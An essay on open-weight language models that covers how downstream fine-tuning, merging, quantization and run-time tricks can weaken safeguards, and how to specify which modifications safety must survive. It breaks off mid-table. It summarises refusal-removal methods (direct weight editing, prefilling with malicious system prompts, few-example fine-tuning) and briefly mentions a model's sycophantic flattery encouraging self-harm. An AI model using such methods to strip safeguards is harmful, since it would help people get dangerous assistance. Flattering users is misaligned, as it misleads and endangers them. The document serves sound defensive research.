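# Specifying which downstream modifications an open-weight model's safety should survive

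## What happens to an open-weight model after release

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and change. Examples include Alibaba's Qwen, Meta's Llama, DeepSeek's R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss. After release, other people compress the model to fit on smaller machines, train it further on their own data, merge it with other models, train other models to imitate it, and sometimes deliberately remove its safeguards. Any of these changes can alter how the model responds to requests for dangerous help. A developer that wants to make a definite safety claim about an open-weight model therefore has to specify which changes the claim covers, and whoever judges the claim has to know what those changes do.

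*Spanner* (2026), a paper on working out which models descend from which, counted 3,265,679 models on Hugging Face, the main platform for sharing weights, on 23 November 2026. Of these, 441,895 were tagged for text generation. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) follows about 1,500 of the main open language models and puts their cumulative downloads at 2.04 billion by March 2026, six times the figure a year earlier.

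### What publishing the weights hands over

A language model consists of a fairly short program and a very long list of numbers, the weights, which determine what text the model produces from a given input. Training sets the weights, which are the expensive part of the model. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B, for instance, has about 27 billion weights. At 16 bits (two bytes) each, they take up roughly 54 gigabytes, which fits on one data-centre graphics card. Anyone who has the file has the whole model and can run it offline, watch its internal activity, change any of its weights and share copies.

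Users of a closed model send text to the developer's server through an API and get text back, so they can reach the weights only through the developer. Once the developer publishes the weights, users can run the model on their own.

Most releases loosely called "open source" leave out the training data and training code, according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint work of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) uses Hugging Face's logs to show that models with disclosed and available training data fell from 79.3% of downloads in 2022 to about 39% in 2025. This matters for safety because someone who downloads a model can change it freely but often cannot check what the developer kept out of its training data.

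### One model and its descendants

Qwen3.5-27B is a good example because the people who changed it left better records than most. Alibaba is the **developer**, the organisation that trained the original model and published its weights. Hugging Face is a **host**, a platform that stores and distributes models.

A Hugging Face user called Jackrong then trained Qwen3.5-27B further on worked reasoning from Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model made by Anthropic, and uploaded the result. That makes Jackrong a **modifier**, anyone who changes a published model or builds a new one from it. VIDRAFT, a company in Seoul, is another. It blended Jackrong's version with Alibaba's original and published the product as Darwin-27B-Opus. Kim, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Darwin Family*, give the arithmetic. For each block of weights $T$,

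$$\theta_M(T) = \theta_{\text{base}}(T) + (1-r)\,\Delta_A(T) + r\,\Delta_B(T)$$

where $\theta_{\text{base}}$ is a shared ancestor, $\Delta_A$ and $\Delta_B$ are the differences between that ancestor and each parent, and $r$ is a mixing ratio between 0 and 1 that can vary from block to block. An automated search tries many sets of ratios and keeps those that score well on reasoning tests. The whole job took about two hours on a single graphics card according to the model card (the description page that accompanies a download), FINAL-Bench's *Darwin-27B-Opus*, or about five according to the paper. Either way it is an afternoon's work.

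Other Hugging Face users, among them bartowski and mradermacher, then compressed the merged model and uploaded their builds. The model needs about 55 gigabytes of graphics memory at full precision but about 16 at 4 bits per weight, which a high-end gaming card can supply. By 22 April 2026, Kim and colleagues counted about 14,000 downloads of the official Darwin-27B-Opus and about 30,500 of other people's builds of it. Meanwhile, VIDRAFT used the merged model as a parent for another merge, specialised in Korean.

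The last party in the chain is the **deployer**, whoever puts a model into use, modified or not. The deployer might be a hobbyist with a gaming card, a firm that builds a customer-service application on a compressed model, or a company that sells access to a model. Featherless' *Darwin-28B-Opus* (2026), for example, is a paid service that runs an 8-bit version of the successor merge, whose parent is a newer Qwen model.

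Tse and colleagues use nearly the same four roles, though they call the modifier an "adapter", which more often means a small file of added weights. One party can fill several roles. For example, VIDRAFT depends on Alibaba just as bartowski depends on VIDRAFT.

Nobody in the chain seems to have measured how the changes affected safety. VIDRAFT tested the merge on nine benchmarks, mostly of reasoning and general knowledge, and ran an automatic check that the new model worked at all. The benchmark closest to a safety test is TruthfulQA, which measures whether a model repeats common misconceptions. Neither the paper nor the model card includes a test of whether Darwin-27B-Opus still declines harmful requests. Any refusal behaviour in its two parents was merged in proportions that the search selected for reasoning scores. That behaviour may well have survived intact, since both parents descend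 from the same Alibaba model, but the published results don't show whether it did.

### Where a model's safety can sit

Whether a safeguard survives a change depends a good deal on where the safeguard is.

Much of what users notice as safety comes from **refusal training**, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests but leaves the dangerous knowledge in its weights. Further training can make the model give out that knowledge again. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* (2025) reports that dozens of training examples and a few minutes are enough to undo current safety fine-tuning, including methods designed to resist tampering.

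A developer can instead try to ensure that the model lacks dangerous knowledge. **Data filtering** leaves dangerous material out of the training data so the model never learns it. **Unlearning** trains a finished model further to try to remove knowledge it already has. The UK AI Security Institute, working with the research group EleutherAI and the University of Oxford, found that filtering could be over ten times more effective at resisting adversarial fine-tuning than defences added after training. Unlearning has mostly turned out to hide knowledge rather than remove it. Tse and colleagues cite work in which fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples broke leading unlearning methods.

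*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026), the broadest survey of the subject, concludes from the work so far that filtering helps when the developer removes a whole scientific or engineering domain, but does not produce durable safeguards for simpler tendencies such as toxicity or the refusal of harmful requests. Filtering can also fail in practice, as one implementation did for gpt-oss. And if someone puts a textbook or scientific paper into the prompt, a model that never learned about biological threats can still answer questions about them without any change to its weights.

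The remaining safeguards are input and output filters, usage monitoring and account bans, all of which sit outside the model. Developers of closed models rely heavily on these, but anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without them. A developer may still have good reason to ship a filter with the weights, since it guards against accidents, stops some unsophisticated misuse and gives honest deployers a starting point for their own safeguards. However, the filter protects only deployments whose operators choose to run it, so a claim about what the *weights* will do after modification can't rely on it.

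### The kinds of modification

The table defines the changes that people make to published models.

| Modification | What the modifier does |
| --- | --- |
| Fine-tuning | Continues training the released weights on new examples, usually far fewer than the developer used. |
| Adapter | Trains a small set of added weights, such as a LoRA (low-rank adaptation), that changes the model's behaviour while the original weights stay fixed. |
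| Merging | Combines the weights of several models arithmetically, without further training. |
| Quantization | Stores the weights with fewer bits, so that the model needs less memory. |
| Pruning | Removes individual weights or sets them to zero. |
| Truncation | Removes whole layers, or whole expert blocks (sub-networks of which the model uses only a few at a time). The word has no fixed meaning in the literature. |
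| Distillation | Trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The student need not share any weights with the teacher. |
| Editing and steering | Rewrites selected weights directly, or shifts the model's internal activity while it runs, in order to strengthen or suppress a behaviour. |

One upload often combines several of these. Jackrong's model is a fine-tune of Qwen and at the same time a distillation of Claude.

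Any of them can be a **benign modification**, which someone makes for a legitimate purpose, or an **adversarial modification**, which someone makes to weaken safeguards. Benign modifications can also weaken safeguards. For example, fine-tuning on ordinary, widely used datasets can erode a model's refusals even when the modifier doesn't intend it. **Tamper resistance** is the degree to which a safeguard holds when someone changes the model's weights or internal activity.

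Users also don't need much skill to get an adversarially modified model, because they can download one that a capable team has already modified and uploaded. Casper and colleagues report that thousands of available open-weight text models have been fine-tuned specifically to disable their safeguards.

### Why the developer cannot fix it later

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version, after which nobody could use the faulty one. Casper and colleagues compare this with gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released with open weights later that year and which had over 3 million downloads a month when they wrote. If the same fault had appeared in that model, OpenAI could have taken down its own download page and published a corrected model, but every existing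 copy would have kept working.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) states that there is no way to roll back all existing copies of a released model. Taking a model down still slows its spread, and a better replacement can make the old version obsolete. But neither measure stops someone from using a copy they have already downloaded or one they find on another site.

The developer of an open-weight model can only release a fix as new weights and hope that people switch, whereas the developer of a closed model can update the server for every user. Modified models are even harder to fix. A fix to Qwen3.5-27B would do nothing for Darwin-27B-Opus until Jackrong repeated the fine-tune, VIDRAFT repeated the merge and each maker of compressed builds compressed the result again. None of them has any duty to Alibaba to do this, and some may have lost interest by then.

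Monitoring an open-weight model is also hard. The developer of a closed model can watch for patterns of misuse and revoke accounts, but the developer of an open-weight model doesn't see the prompts or know how many people are using it. Lambert and Brand note that a large deployment may show up as a single download if the operator copies the weights once and serves them from its own machines, while automated software tests inflate the download counts of small models.

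Tracing a problem back to its source may mean following several poorly labelled modifications. In the sample of heavily used models that Longpre and colleagues annotated by hand, 7% of downloads went to models with two or more rounds of derivation. More than half of the models on Hugging Face had no model card, and fewer than 30% named their parent model, according to *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (2025). In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) studied family trees covering 1.86 million models and found that model cards tend to get shorter as models are modified further, and that licences drift from restrictive to permissive. A warning or use restriction in the developer's original card may therefore be missing after two modifications.

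This makes what the developer does before release more important. Z.AI released its GLM-5.3 model in stages. Vetted security partners tested it first, then the company offered broader access through an API, and it published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. Until it published the weights, the company could still change its plans.

### The tested model and the models in use

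Developers mostly test the model as they release it. Casper and colleagues found that most technical reports for frontier open-weight models contain no evaluation under any kind of tampering. As of March 2026, gpt-oss was the only frontier open-weight model they knew of whose developer had reported adversarial fine-tuning tests run before release.

Yet much of the use is of modified versions. Besides the Darwin figures, Longpre and colleagues found that three groups that mainly repackage and compress other people's models accounted for over 22% of downloads of models created in the year to August 2025. These figures show that testing only the original leaves out much of what people run. They don't establish that most use is of modified models, because downloads are a rough proxy for use and probably undercount big operators running the original weights. Tse and colleagues accordingly tell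 developers to reason about a distribution of possible variants rather than a single system.

The claim that an open-weight model is safe is incomplete without a **survival requirement**. This specifies what safety property must hold after which modifications, and within what limits. For example, a developer might require that the model still decline requests for help with chemical weapons after quantization to no fewer than 4 bits per weight. The limits (training steps, number of examples, computing power, bits per weight) make up the **modification budget**. Without a budget, many requirements would be impossible to meet, because enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards.

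## Listing and sorting the modifications

Whoever writes a survival requirement has to start by listing the modifications it covers. Such lists easily mix operations, such as quantization and LoRA fine-tuning, with purposes, such as misuse and adapting the model for customer service. It makes sense to sort by operation first, because a developer can carry out an operation on its own model before release and measure the result, but can only guess at other people's purposes.

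### Grouping the operations

One way to group operations is by what they add to the model. Quantization, which lowers precision, and pruning and truncation, which remove parts, only take information away. They can damage a model's refusals, but they can't add chemistry knowledge that the developer kept out of the training data.

Further training can. In full fine-tuning the modifier adjusts every weight to fit new examples. In reinforcement learning the modifier supplies tasks and a way of scoring answers, the model produces many attempts, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. An adapter does the same work with far fewer trainable numbers. LoRA, the commonest kind, leaves a weight matrix $W$ as it is and learns two thin matrices whose product is added to it:

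$$W' = W + BA$$

If $W$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million weights. With 16 columns in $B$ and 16 rows in $A$, the adapter has about 131,000 weights, or 0.8% as many. The modifier can share the adapter as a small separate file or permanently add $BA$ to $W$, after which the upload looks much like a full fine-tune. A requirement that covers adapters but not full fine-tuning would therefore be hard to apply to a model found online.

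Combination adds what other people have trained into other models. It includes merging as well as adapter stacking, in which a user loads two or more adapters onto one model so that their changes add up. Distillation adds whatever the student model can learn from the teacher's outputs.

Direct edits, in which the modifier calculates a change to the weights without training, need their own group. For example, the modifier might compare the model's internal activity on harmful and harmless prompts, then alter the weights to strengthen or suppress the difference.

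### Changes that leave the weights alone

Deployers can also change a model's behaviour while it runs. They can write a system prompt (standing instructions that precede the conversation), connect the model to a document search, or adjust its temperature, which controls how random the output is. They can write the opening words of the model's answer and let it continue, which is called prefilling. Because they have the weights, they can also shift the model's internal activity.

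*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* gives a good reason to list interventions made while a model is running, even though they don't produce a new model file. The paper tests three open-weight models of 1 to 9 billion parameters. One of them, SafeLM, had safety built into its original training, and another had a "self-destructive" safeguard, meant to ruin the model if someone fine-tunes it for harm. Combining malicious system prompts with prefilling substantially raised the rate of harmful responses, and so did separately suppressing refusals inside the running model. Both methods took fewer resources than fine-tuning.

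A developer's promise that a model will resist 1,000 steps of harmful fine-tuning means little if users can get the same harmful answers without any fine-tuning. Run-time changes therefore belong on the list, even if the developer promises nothing about them.

### Operation and intent

Knowing the operation often tells you very little about why someone performed it. Quantization is the clearest case. The accounts bartowski and mradermacher, which compressed Darwin-27B-Opus, also compress models whose refusals someone has deliberately removed. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) tracks the distribution of such models on Hugging Face from January 2024 to March 2026. It counts 3,471 originals and 8,164 compressed copies, and finds that only 24% of the people who removed safeguards also repackaged models. Two of the three largest repackagers did the same thing to the weights but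 selected models differently. One had converted more than 26,000 models of all sorts, and the uncensored ones were incidental. The other chose models by keywords that signal missing refusals.

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a toolkit for testing how well safeguards hold, separates accidental from malicious tampering by the modifier's intent. Full fine-tuning and LoRA appear in both groups, but with different training data. A requirement that safety "must survive LoRA fine-tuning" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the data.

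Direct editing can restore safety as well as remove it, though it has a bad reputation because people use it to strip refusals. In *Safety Direction Adapter*, Han and Takahashi (2026) extracted a safety direction from an original model's internal activity and packaged it as a small update that can be applied to other people's fine-tunes of that model. Across eight relatives of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, most of them public fine-tunes, safety scores averaged 4.9 points below the original's, and the update raised them by about 8.5 points.

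Removing refusals is different because its aim defines it, whether the modifier uses fine-tuning, an adapter or a direct edit. Modifiers can still have different uses in mind for the result. Red-teamers (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses) routinely remove refusals to learn what an attacker could get from a model, and OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss before release had the same purpose. 10a Labs examined 1,643 applications on the code-sharing site GitHub that use uncensored models and classed 411 as explicitly malicious. It called the other 1,232 ambiguous because they could serve legitimate or harmful ends.

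Intent is also a poor guide to how much a change damages safety. In tests by Han and Takahashi, a version of Llama-3.2-1B modified to remove refusals scored 1.9 points worse on safety than Meta's original, while one fine-tuned for writing code scored 3.1 points worse. These are single examples of a very small model, and I don't expect the ordering to hold in general, but a developer that tested only against malicious modifiers would have missed the larger drop.

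### How often people make each change

Hugging Face asks uploaders to label how a model derives from its parent, so each type of modification can be roughly counted. *hf derivatives monthly*, a dataset on the site, lists 134,553 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models. Of these, 94,320 (70%) are adapters, 28,908 (21%) are fine-tunes and 9,564 (7%) are quantized builds. The mix varies a lot by developer. Only 28% of the 7,439 derivatives of DeepSeek's models are adapters and 23% are quantized builds, perhaps because its best-known models are too big for most people to run at full precision.

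These figures are incomplete. The merges column reads zero for all twenty organisations in the dataset, which can't be right, since 10a Labs found 547 merges among uncensored models alone. Pruning, truncation and distillation have no column, and nobody can count the models that companies modify in-house and never upload.

Quantized models are downloaded more than adapters, even though fewer of them are uploaded. In the sample that Longpre and colleagues annotated by hand, quantized models rose from 3.8% of downloads in 2024 to 12.2% in 2025, when adapters and similar lightweight fine-tunes accounted for 8.8%. Merged models fell from 3.8% in 2023 to 1.3% in 2025. The typical derivative is therefore an adapter that few people use, which fits with Hugging Face's (2026) finding that about half of all models on the site have fewer than 200 downloads.

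Totals also call for some caution because published counts differ widely. In March 2026 Hugging Face counted more than 113,000 Qwen derivatives, or more than 200,000 including every model tagged "Qwen". Constellation Research quotes a later Hugging Face report that gives 151,448, with 180 to 210 more appearing each day. Fortune (2026) reported in August that Alibaba's own figure was over 300,000. Much of the gap probably comes from different definitions of a derivative, so a specification that cites a total should include the definition used.

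### What each change takes

Cost rarely stops anyone from modifying a model. Casper and colleagues point out that even thousands of fine-tuning steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. They are unsure whether obtaining suitable training data is much of an obstacle.

Skill requirements can fall suddenly. Until November 2025, according to 10a Labs, removing refusals by direct editing required a working knowledge of a model's internals. Then a free tool reduced the job to a single command. The number of new uncensored models rose from about 89 a month to about 338, and the number of people making them grew from roughly 640 to over 1,055. An "expert only" rating for this change made in October would have been wrong by Christmas, so skill ratings need a date and a review.

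In the table, "certain" means a developer should expect the change soon after releasing any popular text model. "Likely" means somebody will probably make the change during the model's life, and "occasional" means it happens to some models but not to many others. The ratings are rough judgements and would be lower for a very large or obscure model.

| Group | Modification | Data needed | Compute and skill | Foreseeability | Does the operation show intent? |
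| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lower precision | Quantization | None, or a small text sample | Minutes to hours on one machine; low skill | Certain | Rarely |
| Removed parts | Pruning | None, or a small text sample | Usually one machine; moderate skill | Occasional | Rarely |
| Removed parts | Truncation | Often some training text to repair the damage | Little to cut, more to repair; moderate skill | Occasional | Rarely |
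| Further training | Full fine-tuning | Dozens to millions of examples | Enough memory to train every weight; moderate skill | Certain | No, but the data may |
| Further training | Adapter training | Dozens to millions of examples | Often one graphics card; low skill | Certain | No, but the data may |
| Further training | Reinforcement learning | Tasks and a way to score answers | Heavy, since the model must generate many attempts; high skill | Likely | No, but the scoring may |
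| Combination | Merging | None, or test questions to guide a search | Minutes to hours; low to moderate skill | Likely | Rarely, but the choice of parents may |
| Combination | Adapter stacking | None beyond the adapters | Almost none; low skill | Likely | Rarely, but the choice of adapters may |
| Transfer | Distillation | Many outputs from the teacher | The cost of training the student; moderate skill | Likely | Rarely, but the choice of outputs may |
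| Direct edits | Weight editing | A small set of contrasting prompts | Little; low skill with ready-made tools | Certain | Only once one knows which behaviour it strengthens or suppresses |
| Run time | Prompts, prefilling, retrieval, settings, steering | None, or a set of documents | No training; low skill, except for steering | Certain | No, but the prompt or the steered behaviour may |
| Defined by its aim | Refusal removal, by any route | A few examples or prompts | Little; low skill with ready-made tools | Certain | Yes as to refusals, no as to what the modifier wants them gone for |

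### What existing schemes leave out

In *The regulation of fine-tuning*, Hacker and Holweg rank ways of customising a model from low to high, as groundwork for a legal test of when a modifier takes on a developer's duties. Their scale runs from prompting through settings, document retrieval and custom GPTs (packaged prompts and documents) to fine-tuning and distillation. It omits quantization, pruning and merging. The amount of customisation is also an unreliable guide to risk, because prompts and prefilling are at the bottom of the scale but can still undermine safety.

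Hossain and colleagues built a suite of nine attacks: two benign kinds of fine-tuning, six malicious kinds, and one that disturbs the model's internal activity. That makes it useful for comparing fine-tuning threats. But a model could do well on all nine and still stop refusing harmful requests when someone quantizes it or merges it with another model.

Casper and colleagues come closest to a full list of modifications. They name changes that can impair safety but researchers have not yet tested adversarially against tamper-resistant training: pruning, low-rank edits, attacks on internal activity, merging, quantization, distillation and the insertion of backdoors (hidden behaviours that a trigger sets off). They focus on the worst case, so they don't rate how likely each change is in ordinary use, and they list the changes individually.

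### Changes in sequence

Real models often go through several changes in a row. Mistral AI published Mistral-Small-24B with open weights. Venice.ai, a company that sells access to AI models, then commissioned an uncensored version, made by fine-tuning and direct editing. It reportedly refuses only 2.2% of the time. Community members repackaged it as 73 further uploads, mostly compressed. 10a Labs found 77 GitHub projects that use either this model or Venice's paid service.

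If Mistral AI had tested its original model at 4 bits and found the refusals intact, that result would be correct but would not apply to those 73 uploads, because their refusals had been removed before compression. The intent behind one step may also differ from the intent behind the next, since someone who compresses an uncensored model may just be working through a queue of requests.

Chains like this are common enough to plan for. Laufer and colleagues recorded 191,072 parent-and-child pairs of fine-tunes and 40,922 chains that continue to a grandchild, which implies that about one fine-tune in five started from another fine-tune. Some of those intermediate models are the developer's own, such as the chat version of a base model. A few families go nearly 40 generations deep. *Can a Crow Hatch a Falcon?* (2025) lists 143 models in the Qwen2.5-7B family alone, made by fine-tuning, merging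 or several rounds of merging.

The order of modifications can also matter, so two models labeled "fine-tuned and quantized" may behave differently. If a modifier fine-tunes a model and then quantizes it, the rounding changes the newly trained weights and may disrupt the effects of fine-tuning. If the modifier quantizes the model first and then trains an adapter on it, which is a common way to save memory, the adapter's training can compensate for the rounding.

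Nobody can test every sequence. The eleven operations in the table make 121 ordered pairs and 1,331 ordered triples, without counting variations in the data or the number of bits. Model family trees help narrow these down. Laufer and colleagues traced the tree of IBM's Granite 3.1 through 147 models and five generations. Of Granite 3.1's eighteen direct children, five are fine-tunes and thirteen are quantized builds, and only two, both fine-tunes, had children of their own. Quantization therefore tends to come last, so the sequences most worth listing are fine-tuning followed by quantization and merging followed by quantization. The longer chain behind Darwin-27B-Opus (fine-tune, merge, quantize) is a sensible third.

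Each sequence of modifications needs its own line in the specification, which should state whether a limit applies to each modification or to the whole sequence. Otherwise, five parties could modify the model in turn, each staying within a limit of 1,000 training steps, and the final model would have had 5,000.

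## Stating what must survive, and within what limits

"Safety should survive fine-tuning" is a reasonable aim, but nobody can check it because it doesn't specify what counts as safety, which fine-tuning it covers, or how much safety the model may lose. Two testers could run honest experiments on the same model and reach opposite verdicts. A survival requirement must define all three before testing begins.

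### The general form

A checkable requirement limits how harmful a model may become after any modification of a given kind within a given budget, and counts only modified models that are still useful. In symbols, for every modification $T$ in a class $C$,

$$\text{if } \mathrm{cost}(T) \le b \ \text{ and } \ U(T(M)) \ge u \cdot U(M), \quad \text{then } H(T(M)) < h$$

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
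| --- | --- | --- |
| $M$ | The released model | The 16-bit weights published on a stated date |
| $T$ | One particular modification; $T(M)$ is the resulting model | One LoRA fine-tune on one dataset with one set of training settings |
| $C$ | The class of modifications covered | LoRA fine-tuning on ordinary business, coding or creative text |
| $b$ | The modification budget | 1,000 training steps |
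| $H$ | A harmfulness score | The share of a fixed list of harmful requests that the model answers |
| $h$ | The harmfulness limit | 25% |
| $U$ | A usefulness score | Accuracy on a test of general knowledge |
| $u$ | The share of $M$'s usefulness that $T(M)$ must keep | 0.9 |

"Every $T$" includes every choice that the class and budget leave open to the modifier. If the class is just "LoRA fine-tuning", it includes fine-tuning on harmful data, at any learning rate (the size of the adjustment at each step). *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026), a paper on making models hard to fine-tune for harm, likewise assumes that the attacker controls the training settings and has a limited training budget.

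The usefulness condition excludes broken models. Heavy training can produce a model that agrees to every harmful request but is too incompetent to help with any of them. Hossain and colleagues searched for the training settings that maximized Qwen3-8B's harmfulness score. With no usefulness condition, full fine-tuning cut the model's accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, from 59% to 18%. Their main results therefore include only modified models that lose at most 10% of their original score, which corresponds to $u = 0.9$. When they allowed a 20% loss instead, they found more harmful versions, so the choice of $u$ can determine whether a model's safety counts as having survived.

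This condition can also exclude a dangerous model, one that has lost much of its general ability but kept enough knowledge of chemistry to help someone make a weapon. Hossain and colleagues accept that a successful attack may not need to preserve general ability. For the most severe harms, it makes sense to measure usefulness in a related harmless subject, such as ordinary chemistry, or to set $u$ much lower.

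### Choices that change the verdict

The limit $h$ can be a fixed ceiling or the original model's score plus a permitted rise. A ceiling suits severe harms, where the final level of danger matters more than how the model reached it. A permitted rise isolates the effect of the modification, but it allows higher final scores for models that were unsafe to begin with. On the 0-to-1 harmfulness score that Hossain and colleagues use, Mistral-7B-Instruct scored 0.64 before any tampering and 0.90 after the worst attack, so it would meet a requirement that allowed a rise of 0.3. A specification can avoid this by setting both limits and applying the stricter one.

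**Worst case or average.** The general form is a worst-case requirement, since one bad $T$ is enough to break it. That suits adversarial modification, because an attacker needs to succeed only once and can then share the result. An average is more informative about accidents, where many people fine-tune for their own purposes and the developer wants to know what typically happens. Across the malicious attacks in Hossain and colleagues' suite, the apparent benefit of post-training Qwen3-4B was twice as large on average as in the worst case. The post-trained version averaged 0.76 and the base version 0.84, while their worst-case scores were 0.85 and 0.89. An average also depends on which modifications the tester includes, and adding ones the model easily withstands will lower it.

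**Refusal or missing capability.** If the property is refusal, $H$ measures how readily the model helps with harmful requests. If it is missing capability, $H$ is the score on a test of dangerous knowledge after testers have removed refusals that could hide the capability. A model trained on filtered data might answer every question about nerve agents confidently but incorrectly, which would fail the refusal requirement but meet the missing-capability requirement.

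Some scores mix the two properties. StrongREJECT, which Hossain and colleagues report, reflects both whether the model complies and how specific and convincing its answer is. After tampering, the instruction-tuned Llama 3 models generally scored as more harmful than their base versions, although both refused about equally often. The difference seems to come from better-written answers, but someone who saw only the score could mistake it for weaker refusals.

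**The unit of the budget.** Training steps are easy to count, but a step that processes 64 examples covers sixteen times as much data as one that processes four. A limit on the number of examples avoids this problem but doesn't restrict how harmful the examples are or how many times the modifier reuses them. Compute allows comparisons between methods, but the same amount allows more training with LoRA than with full fine-tuning. Money is the easiest unit for outsiders to understand, but prices change, so a budget in dollars needs a date. None of these units suits quantization, which takes almost no compute or money at any setting, so the natural limit there is the number of bits per weight.

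The attack budget can matter more than the defence. Hossain and colleagues tuned the Booster defence against a weakened attack, with at most 64 training steps and data that was only 2% harmful. On Qwen3-8B, it reduced harmfulness after the attack from 0.56 to 0.07. Against the full-strength attack, every defended model in the same experiment scored at least 0.82. Reporting the first result without the attack budget would be truthful but badly misleading.

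### A worked example

In this hypothetical example, a developer releases a model that answers 6% of a fixed list of harmful requests and scores 70 on a usefulness test. Testers then fine-tune it with LoRA on five ordinary datasets, for 1,000 steps each.

| Training data (invented) | Harmful requests answered | Usefulness score | Share of usefulness kept |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (original model) | 6% | 70 | 100% |
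| Customer-service chats | 8% | 69 | 99% |
| Computer code | 11% | 71 | 101% |
| Medical notes | 14% | 68 | 97% |
| Role-play fiction | 24% | 66 | 94% |
| Badly formatted web text | 41% | 42 | 60% |

With $u = 0.9$, the web-text model doesn't count. The worst remaining result is 24% and the average of the remaining four is 14.25%. Different versions of the requirement then give different verdicts:

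| Requirement | Result | Limit | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Worst case, ceiling of 25% | 24% | 25% | Pass |
| Worst case, rise of less than 10 points | 24% | 16% | Fail |
| Average, rise of less than 10 points | 14.25% | 16% | Pass |
| Worst case, ceiling of 25%, no usefulness condition | 41% | 25% | Fail |
| Average, rise of less than 10 points, no usefulness condition | 19.6% | 16% | Fail |

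All five rows describe the same model and experiments. A developer that chose the requirement after seeing the results could pick whichever version the model passed, so the testers should have the requirement in writing before they begin.

The role-play result matters whatever the verdict, because a deployer building a storytelling app would want to know that harmless-looking creative data quadrupled the rate of harmful answers. Publishing the individual results alongside the verdict lets such deployers apply their own limits.

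### Four conditions for an immunised model

The general form limits what a modification may do to the model, but a developer could still pass by releasing a model that was useless from the start. Rosati and colleagues (2024) set out a fuller list of conditions in *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks*. They call a model "immunised" against harmful fine-tuning if it meets the first three of the four conditions below; the fourth is optional.

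**Resistance** is closest to the general form. The defender sets a harmfulness limit, which Rosati and colleagues write as $\phi$. Let $t^*$ be the first training step at which the model exceeds this limit. Strong resistance means the model never exceeds it, however long the attacker trains. Weak resistance means $t^*$ is more steps than the attacker can run. Since enough fine-tuning can undo any current model's safeguards, a developer can realistically claim only weak resistance, and has to state how many steps the claim covers.

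Rosati and colleagues propose two ways to set $\phi$. One sets it to the original model's harmfulness, which permits no increase. The other requires only that the defended model be less harmful than an undefended model after the same attack. They regard the second as a useful early research goal but don't think meeting it makes a model defended.

**Stability** means that the immunised model performs about as well on harmless tasks as it would have without the defence. The general form doesn't test this, because its baseline, $U(M)$, is the usefulness of the model as released, with the defence already applied. Hossain and colleagues found that a defence called TAR lowered the worst-case harmfulness of Llama-3-8B-Instruct by 0.12, but also cut its MMLU-Pro score from about 45% to about 18% before any attack. A modified version could keep 90% of that 18% and still be far less useful than the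 undefended model. A specification for a defended model therefore needs a separate line comparing it with the undefended version.

**Generalisation** means the defence works against data the developer didn't use to build it. In the easier, in-domain case, the developer trains the defence on some examples of toxic text and the attacker uses different ones. In the cross-domain case, the attacker uses data for another kind of harm, such as answers to questions about crime. The class $C$ in the general form must therefore include datasets the developer kept out of the defence's training.

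**Trainability** means that others can still fine-tune the immunised model for harmless tasks in roughly the usual number of steps. It's optional because a model that nobody can fine-tune is still protected. However, Rosati and colleagues expect that such a model would give people who only wanted harmless training a reason to undo the defence.

They illustrate the conditions with a small experiment on Llama-2-7B-chat. They set $\phi$ at 1.22, the original model's average score for its answers to harmful questions on a scale from 1 (harmless) to 5 (very harmful). Their immunised version resisted harmful training for 75 steps, which was one pass over 300 examples, and kept its general language ability. It failed on trainability, because it could no longer learn a harmless task of converting sentences about video games into structured data. At the one higher learning rate they tried, training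 did produce harmful behaviour. They present the experiment as a demonstration of how to measure the conditions, and it's a good one, because reporting only the 75 steps of resistance would have made the result seem much stronger.

Rosati and colleagues' framework covers only supervised fine-tuning, in which the modifier supplies example answers, and not reinforcement learning or direct editing. Its stability condition is easy to apply to other modifications. Its resistance condition is measured in training steps, so it needs a new unit for modifications such as merging and quantization, which have none.

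### Precedents for naming changes in advance

Regulators already let companies name future changes to a product and have them assessed before they happen. Under the EU AI Act's *Article 43*, a high-risk AI system, such as one that screens job applicants, needs a new conformity assessment (a check against the Act's requirements) after any substantial modification. Paragraph 4 makes an exception for systems that continue to learn once in use. Changes that the provider had already determined at the first assessment and described in the technical documentation "shall not constitute a substantial modification". The Act's *Recital 128* explains that the exception covers systems that automatically adapt how they carry out their functions. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the obligations for high-risk systems but did not change this paragraph.

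*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels policy centre CERRE, notes that the exception covers only changes that stay within the bounds of the original risk assessment. It also suggests that regulators could periodically check whether many small updates have added up to a substantial one. The same problem arises when five modifiers each use a full budget of 1,000 steps.

A planned change to one AI system can make a combination of systems work less well, even if each system still meets its own specification. In one of CERRE's hypothetical cases, a hospital uses one system to score patients' surgical risk, and two others use the scores to advise on anaesthesia and to set alarm thresholds after surgery. The first system's provider recalibrates it under a plan declared in advance, and its accuracy improves. But the other two now receive scores from a different range than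 the one used to validate them, so the alarms may become less reliable.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a more detailed scheme for medical software, the predetermined change control plan. The current guidance is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). A manufacturer submits the plan when it applies to sell a device, and once the FDA has authorised both, it can make the listed changes without applying again. As the FDA's 2024 version sets out, a plan has three parts, which correspond closely to those of a survival requirement:

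| Part of the FDA plan | What it contains | Counterpart in a survival requirement |
| --- | --- | --- |
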